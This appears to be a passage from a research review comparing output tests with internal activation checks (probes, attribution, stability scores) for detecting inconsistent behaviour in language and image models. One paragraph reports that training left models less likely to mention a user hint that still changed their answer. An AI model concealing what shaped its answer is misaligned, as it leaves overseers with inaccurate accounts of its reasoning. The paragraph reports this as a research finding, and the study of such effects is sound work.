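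The effect of the training also depends on which internal quantity it matches, and a quantity that works for one transformation can make behavior worse under another. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added versions that match a model's attention weights or the numbers inside its feed-forward layers. Both reduced sycophancy more than matching outputs did. But when a user kept rejecting the model's answers, all three internal methods made the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 produce more distressed replies than before training, while matching outputs almost eliminated them.

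*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness of matching outputs, found in two open models. Training made the models follow the user's hint less often, at least for the type of hint in the training data. But when a hint still changed the answer, the models were less likely to mention it. The clean answers they had learned to copy never mentioned a hint, so the training discouraged them from mentioning one. Basing the reward only on how often a model follows the hint, without constraining the rest of the reply, largely avoided this.

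Neither method makes a model's behaviour good in the first place. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request, because training on the others might have made it consistently unsafe.

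## Whether internal checks find what output tests miss

A tester can run an output test and an internal test on the same pair of inputs, such as the Paris statement and its French translation. Each pair then falls into one of four cells:

| | Probe's readout stays the same | Probe's readout changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer stays the same** | Neither test finds a difference | Only the internal test finds one |
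| **Model's answer changes** | Only the output test finds one | Both tests find one |

The top-left cell contains the pairs that the model handles well, but it also contains pairs that the model gets wrong consistently and pairs where the probe detects a cue that remains after translation. In the bottom-right cell, the output test alone would have revealed the problem, though the readout may help show the layer where it begins.

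A pair falls in the bottom-left cell when the change happened in a part of the model that the probe doesn't read. For example, the activations may represent the Paris statement as true in both languages, while the later layers use that information correctly only in English.

Only the top-right cell could justify the extra work of an internal test. Some of its pairs may contain a fault that hasn't yet affected the answer. Others will be harmless or come from a faulty probe.

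Pairs of this kind are bound to be common, because many different activations produce the same answer. Shi and Li explain this with the model's last step, which picks the token y if

w_y·h + b_y ≥ w_j·h + b_j for every other token j.

Here h is the final activation, and w_y and b_y are the weights and the constant that the model uses to score y. The inequalities define a region of activation space. Suppose the only possible answers are "true", with weights (1, 0), and "false", with weights (−1, 0), and both constants are zero. The model then answers "true" whenever the activation's first number is positive, so (3, 2) and (0.1, 2) give the same answer. But the second activation is close to the boundary, so one more rewording might change the answer to "false".

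Moving from (3, 2) to (3, 40) is a much larger change than moving from (3, 2) to (0.1, 2), but it brings the activation no closer to the boundary. A large internal change can therefore be harmless and a small one risky. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) accordingly treats the size of an internal change and its effect on the response as separate quantities. To show that internal tests find real faults, a tester needs evidence that pairs in the top-right cell later fail.

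### The same label for a different reason

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, looked for such pairs in networks that classify photographs. One network labelled a picture "hummingbird" because of the bird's head and body. When they rotated the picture, the label stayed the same, so an ordinary metamorphic test would have found no defect, but the network now relied on a flower with a similar outline.

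The researchers used attribution rather than probes. They used a tool called DeepLIFT to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output, then joined neighbouring high-scoring pixels into regions and dropped isolated ones. They call these regions the network's "decision". To compare two decisions, they turned rotated pictures back and measured the overlap by intersection over union, as Schwalbe did for body parts.

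The regions seem to capture what the networks relied on. Keeping only these regions of a picture left the label unchanged about 96% to 98% of the time, and masking them changed it 92% to 100% of the time.

The test used 10,000 pairs for each of ten networks. In every pair, the label stayed the same after a change such as blurring, rotation, fog or a different artistic style. In nearly half of the pairs, the two decisions had an overlap below 0.5.

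To find out what an overlap score means, the researchers asked 25 people 10,000 questions. For most of the questions, doctoral students judged whether two decisions relied on the same parts of the picture. People tended to answer "different" when the overlap was below 0.5, but they clearly agreed only at around 0.2. With 0.2 as the cutoff, 20% to 30% of the same-label pairs had different decisions.

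About 1.5% of the altered pictures got a wrong label, so out of 1,000, an output test would flag about 15, and the decision test would flag roughly 200 to 300 more. Yuan and colleagues count these extra cases as hidden defects. But the participants judged whether two decisions differed, not whether the network was faulty. A network that recognises a bird by its head in one picture and by its wings in another may be working well.

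The researchers argue that a network that makes inconsistent decisions will eventually mislabel other pictures. They confirmed that the flower alone was enough for the network to apply the label "hummingbird", which is good evidence of a fault in that case. For the other pairs, we would need to know whether low overlap predicts later errors.

The results also depend heavily on the threshold. The suggested threshold for safety-critical uses such as driving is an overlap of 0.8. When the artistic style changed, even the highest overlap only approached 0.8, so nearly every picture would fail and the test would not separate good networks from bad ones.

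### Can the answer change when the readout doesn't?

Yuan and colleagues also have a table of four combinations, in which they mark the one with the same decision and different labels as "not feasible" because it would violate the nature of a neural network. This is correct if "decision" means all the values the network has computed up to some layer. If those values match, the later layers receive the same input and must produce the same output.

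A set of image regions shows where the evidence is but not what it looks like, so a network could rely on a dog's face in both the sharp and the blurred version of a photograph and still name two different breeds. The reported results don't rule out such cases. Whenever the label changed, the overlap was below 0.8, but a pair with an overlap of 0.5 would count as "the same decision" under the 0.2 threshold.

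A probe captures even less. As the earlier example with two-number activations showed, two versions of a statement can get the same probe score and still affect the output differently. Cases in the bottom-left cell can therefore occur with probes, and a tester who ran only the internal test would miss them.

Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles*, give an example from another kind of internal check. They rotated small pictures of clothing until a network mislabelled them, then asked whether the network's activations looked unusual. For each unit in the layer before the output, they had recorded how often each level of activation occurred among the training pictures of each class. They measured how unusual a picture was by

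distance = −Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is how probable unit i's activation is for the class that the network predicted. Pictures made of random noise mostly had much larger distances than real ones. But for seven of the ten classes, the distances of the mislabelled pictures were spread over a wide range that overlapped with those of ordinary pictures. An alarm set to ignore ordinary pictures would miss many of these errors, whereas comparing the labels before and after rotation catches all of them.

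The distances differed on average, so the check was of some use. It compared each picture with its predicted class as a whole. Comparing each picture with its unrotated original might have been more sensitive.

### Do stable activations predict later accuracy?

Shi and Li provide the most direct evidence on whether internal differences predict later errors in language models. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, contains 2,592 facts and 1,819 maths problems. Each item appears in its original form and in versions that change the wording, format, context or language, making 76,766 queries in total. They tested 16 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

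The two stability scores compare whole activations, without using a trained probe or labels. The activations come from the last token of the question, just before the answer begins, in the final quarter of the layers. Before the comparison, a linear map called J-Lens converts the activations from different layers into a common space.

**Latent state stability (LSS)** measures how far one item drifts. Let v be an item's average activation in its original form and v′ its average activation under one kind of change, such as translation. The drift is

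d = ‖A(v′) − v‖ / β.

A is the shift, rotation and rescaling that best maps the changed versions of other items onto their originals, so it removes what the change does to all items alike. β is the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. A drift of 1 therefore means that translating a fact moved its activation as far as swapping it for another fact would. To get the score, the researchers take the median drift over the kinds of change, average it over the layers to get D, and calculate

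LSS = 1 / (1 + D).

The score is 1 when there is no drift and 0.5 when the drift is 1. Because A can include a rotation, an item may score 1 even though a fixed probe would fail on it.

**Knowledge topology stability (KTS)** measures whether items of the same kind keep their arrangement. After subtracting the group's average activation, the researchers calculate the distance between every two items, 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), under each of two conditions. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances,

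KTS = average of ρ(distances in one condition, distances in the other),

over pairs of conditions and layers. Suppose three facts have distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in English. If the French distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, they are in the same order and the correlation is 1. If they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the first two have changed places and it falls to 0.5.

Both scores passed a test with hard negatives. Replacing a fact with a different one of the same kind changed LSS by 0.44 to 0.47, while harmless changes changed it by only 0.12 to 0.27.

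They then checked whether stability predicts accuracy. They kept only the items a model answered correctly in their original form, set aside one kind of change at a time, and calculated stability scores from the other kinds. The table shows how often the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was still correct under the change they had set aside.

| Score | High stability | Low stability |
|---|---|---|
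| LSS, for single items | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| KTS, for kinds of item | 90.1% | 65.8% |

The differences are large and the later errors are real, evidence that the image study lacks. But a model may well be both more stable and more accurate on famous facts. KTS describes a whole group of facts, such as those about people's native languages, so its gap may only show that some groups are easier than others. A tester might also have found the fragile items from the outputs alone.

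Shi and Li therefore measured what the internal scores add to other information. One classifier predicted which answers would change from the model, the kind of fact and the kind of change. Adding the drift that remained after alignment raised its AUROC by only 1.20 points (on a scale where perfect ranking is 100). That gain is probably real, because drift calculated with the map for the wrong kind of change added only 0.11 points, with an interval that included zero.

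The comparison with output features is more relevant here. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failures under held-out changes.

| Predictor | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Output features only | 0.599 | 0.715 |
| With LSS | 0.610 | 0.717 |
| With KTS | 0.615 | 0.726 |
| With both | 0.615 | 0.733 |

Adding both scores raises the AUROC by less than two points for either model. Adding LSS alone raises it by just 0.2 points for the larger model, although LSS is the only one of the two that describes single items. Much of the gain comes from knowing which kinds of fact are fragile, which a tester might learn by counting past failures for each kind.

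### How internal is a late activation?

The researchers chose the late layers partly based on activation patching. They replaced a changed question's last activation with the one from the original question, or with one from a different item of the same kind, and counted how often the model then answered correctly.

| Depth in the model | Activation from the same item | Activation from a different item |
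|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 38% | 36% |
| 50% to 75% | 64% | 34% |
| Final quarter | 87% | 7% |

So the late activations carry information about the specific item, and the model uses it. But these activations are also close to the output. Copying just one brings the right answer with it 87% of the time, so that activation largely determines the answer. A stability score from these layers may overlap heavily with a careful output test, which would help explain why it adds so little.

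Earlier layers are further from the output, but they rank the models differently. When Shi and Li calculated LSS and KTS at 40% to 60% depth, the rankings of the 16 models correlated with the original rankings at only 0.14 for LSS and −0.10 for KTS. When they used plain activations instead of J-Lens in the final quarter, the correlations were 0.47 for LSS and 0.89 for KTS. Two testers who made different but defensible choices could therefore disagree about which model is more stable.

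High stability doesn't imply correctness either. On the maths problems, the smallest Gemma 3 model had an average LSS of 0.68 and an accuracy of 2%, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had an LSS of 0.57 and an accuracy of 76%.

### Two tests that changed different things

Outputs and internals can also seem to differ because the two tests applied different changes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared outputs and internals in 21 models with a method called P-StaT. The method starts with true statements that a model accepts, about cities, medicines and word meanings. It then treats some other statements as true as well and counts retractions, which are the original statements the model no longer accepts.

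The added statements are neither true nor false in the real world. Some come from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others use invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

In the behavioural test, the researchers put 100 such statements into the prompt and asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. These are the median shares of retractions:

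| Statements added to the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

In the internal test, the median was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. These figures alone may not show that the models kept their beliefs internally while changing their answers.

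In the internal test, the researchers changed the labels of the added statements from "not true" to "true" in the probe's training data and trained a new probe. They did not put the added statements before the test statements in the models' input, so the activation for "The city of Surat is located in India" was exactly the same before and after the relabeling. The internal figure therefore measures how far the probe's boundary moved when its training labels changed, not how the model's activations respond to a strange prompt.

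The behavioural figure also needs careful interpretation, because "neither" counts as a retraction. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model may choose "neither" more often without having lost the fact about Surat.

A matched internal test would apply the original probe to the activation for the Surat statement after the same 100 sentences. If the probe's readout stayed at "true" while the answer changed, the pair would belong in the bottom-left cell. Dies and colleagues needed only about 70 hours of computing on one type of high-end chip for all their experiments, so this addition should take little computing time.

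### An internal score tested against later behaviour

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad came closer to a fair test in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026). They propose that a model may support two statements equally strongly, but its support for one may be less firm. For example, it may rate both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as true but also rate "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

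To measure this for a statement P, they collected the statements x that the model didn't reject, and applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". The score is

stability(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where Pr(P | x) is the probe's probability that the combined sentence is true, and t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as true. If P stays above t for 90 of 100 statements, its stability is 0.9.

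They then paired statements that had similar probabilities on their own but different stability, and put both through three rounds of disagreement from a user. If u₀ is the probability that the model first gives to its answer and u₁ to u₃ are the probabilities after each challenge, its movement is

movement = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

The less stable statement moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026. The 95% interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

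This design has two strengths that most of the others lack: the researchers used later behaviour as the criterion, and the challenges were quite different from the sentences used to calculate the score. However, they matched the statements by the probe's probability, not by the model's confidence in its own answer (u₀). The less stable statements may have had less confident answers, in which case an output test would also have predicted the movement. The formula also counts any rise in support for the original answer as movement, so a high value isn't necessarily a failure.

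### Steady answers with different activations

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, argues that output tests can't distinguish a model that resists a misleading prompt from one that fails to notice it. Cheon asked three models questions about settled science, such as the causes of climate change, with and without remarks in which the user doubted the consensus. A judge rated the answers from 0 to 3, and the doubts made almost no difference to the ratings for any of the models.

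A linear probe distinguished the sceptical prompts from the neutral ones with 100% accuracy in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but only 72% in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's steadiness is accidental, because the model barely represents the user's doubt.

But finer output measures had already shown differences between the models. When the user was sceptical, a score for language that asserts the consensus rose by about 0.12 in Llama (from 0.066 to 0.185), 0.054 in Qwen and 0.002 in Mistral. An output test also showed that over a conversation with five rounds of growing scepticism, Mistral became more assertive (+0.17 on the judge's scale), while Qwen's assertiveness fell the most (−0.22).

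That is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if clearly representing the user's doubt made a model reliably steady. Mistral's reaction also suggests that it represented the doubt somewhere and the probe missed it. Judging by the width of the intervals, each probe used only about 50 prompts, which is very few for activations with thousands of dimensions.

Cheon also patched the activation from a neutral prompt into Llama's response to a sceptical one. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the items, but the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39). The output tests found the failures, and the internal test may have suggested an explanation for them.

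### Answers that only the activations contain

In the reverse case, a model's activations contain a right answer that its outputs lack. Shi and Li cite work including Orgad and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) for the finding that activations can encode whether an answer is true, what kind of error it contains, and correct answers that the model doesn't generate. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, also identified right answers that the models hadn't produced in any attempt. Models given long prompts often located the item they needed but still answered wrongly.

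If a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in French while the internal readout stays correct, the output test finds the fault. The readout helps locate it by suggesting that the fact survived translation and that the problem lies in how later layers use it.

If the model is wrong in both languages, neither consistency test finds anything:

| Version of the Paris statement | Model's answer | Probe's readout |
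|---|---|---|
| English | False | True |
| French | False | True |

A model's answers to two versions of a statement can agree with each other, and so can the probe readouts, even when the answers contradict the readouts. To notice this, a tester has to compare the answer with the readout for the same input. This comparison needs only one version of the statement, and it can detect consistent errors, which metamorphic tests can't.

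A disagreement between the probe and the model's output doesn't show which is right, because the probe may be at fault. The tester can use disagreements to choose which statements to check by hand.

### False alarms, cost and access

Both output tests and internal checks raise false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked output-test violations by hand and found that more than a third weren't real faults. The nearest equivalent for internal checks is the human judgements in the image study, but these show only that people can see a difference, not that the difference is a fault.

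A person can at least read two answers and decide whether they conflict, but can't tell just by looking at a probe's readout whether a fall from 2 to 0.5 matters. The tester has to set a threshold, and that choice affects how many inconsistencies the test flags. In the image study, moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly doubled the share of pairs that failed.

Output measures can also disagree with each other. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 models texts damaged in six ways. With 30% of the text altered, replacing tokens at random and replacing words at random changed GPT-2's generated text about equally (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). But replacing tokens made the text much less probable to the model than replacing words did (a negative log-likelihood of 8.6 against 7.4). If an internal test finds something that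 one output measure missed, another output measure might have found it too.

Chan and colleagues also found that ranking the six kinds of damage by activation similarity gave a related but different order from ranking them by the output measures. Part of the difference arises because misspelling a word can change how many tokens it is split into, so the original and misspelled versions no longer line up token by token.

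The amount of computation depends on the internal method. Attribution is slow because it needs an extra backward pass through the network. Yuan and colleagues found that it cut the speed of a large image network from about 6,000 pictures a minute to 1,600. A linear probe adds almost no computation because its score is a single weighted sum.

An internal test of a language model can take less compute than an output test. If the tester reads the activation just before the answer, the model doesn't have to write the answer, which could run to 512 tokens for the maths problems in EpiStableBench. But this reading can't detect anything that goes wrong while the model works through the problem.

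Preparing a test usually takes more work than running it. Both internal and output tests need matched versions of each item, and 20 people screened the questions in EpiStableBench. An internal test may also need labelled training data, a choice of layer and controls to distinguish a faulty probe from an inconsistent model. Some internal scores need many items of the same kind, whereas an output test can find a violation with one pair. When Shi and Li calculated KTS from 50 items per group, 47% of the estimates met their standard of reliability, compared with 86% for 100 items and all of them for 200.

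The hardest limit to overcome is access to a model's internals. An outsider can send the Paris statement to a commercial model in twenty languages but usually can't see its activations. The language-model experiments in this comparison all used models with open weights and at most 72 billion parameters. The companies that train the largest models could run internal tests on them or give auditors the access to do so.

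### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether internal tests catch faults that output tests miss, a tester could proceed like this:

1. Take statements that the model judges correctly in their original wording, and write several altered versions of each.
2. Give the same versions to both tests. The output test scores each statement by how much the model's answers and their probabilities change, and the internal test scores it by how much the readout changes.
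3. Use a separate set of statements to choose the layer and to set both thresholds, so that the two tests have the same false-alarm rate.
4. Collect later failures from versions that neither test has used, such as new languages, long documents and conversations.
5. Count the failures that only the internal test predicted.

The third step matters because a more sensitive test always looks better if one ignores its false alarms. Suppose that out of 1,000 statements, the model later fails on 100. A false alarm is a statement that a test flags but that doesn't fail later. These are made-up results:

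| Test | Later failures flagged, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Output test | 40 | 45 |
| Internal test, loose threshold | 70 | 270 |
| Internal test, strict threshold | 35 | 45 |

When both tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the internal test catches slightly fewer failures than the output test. With the loose threshold, the internal test seems far better.

The internal test could still be worth running. Suppose that 20 of the 35 failures it flags are also among the 40 that the output test flags, so it finds 15 that the output test missed. Flagging every statement that either test flags would catch 55 failures, but it could also raise up to 90 false alarms. So the tester should loosen the output test until it raises as many false alarms as the combination does, and see whether it also catches 55 failures. The output test should also get the same resources. If labelling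 data for a probe takes a week, the tester should spend another week adding paraphrases to the output test.

Shi and Li come closest to this design. They used the same items for both kinds of predictor, tested how well each predicted failures under held-out changes, and included output features as a baseline. But they measured AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. An overall gain of less than two points is compatible with a larger gain, or none, at the low false-alarm rates that a practical test would use.
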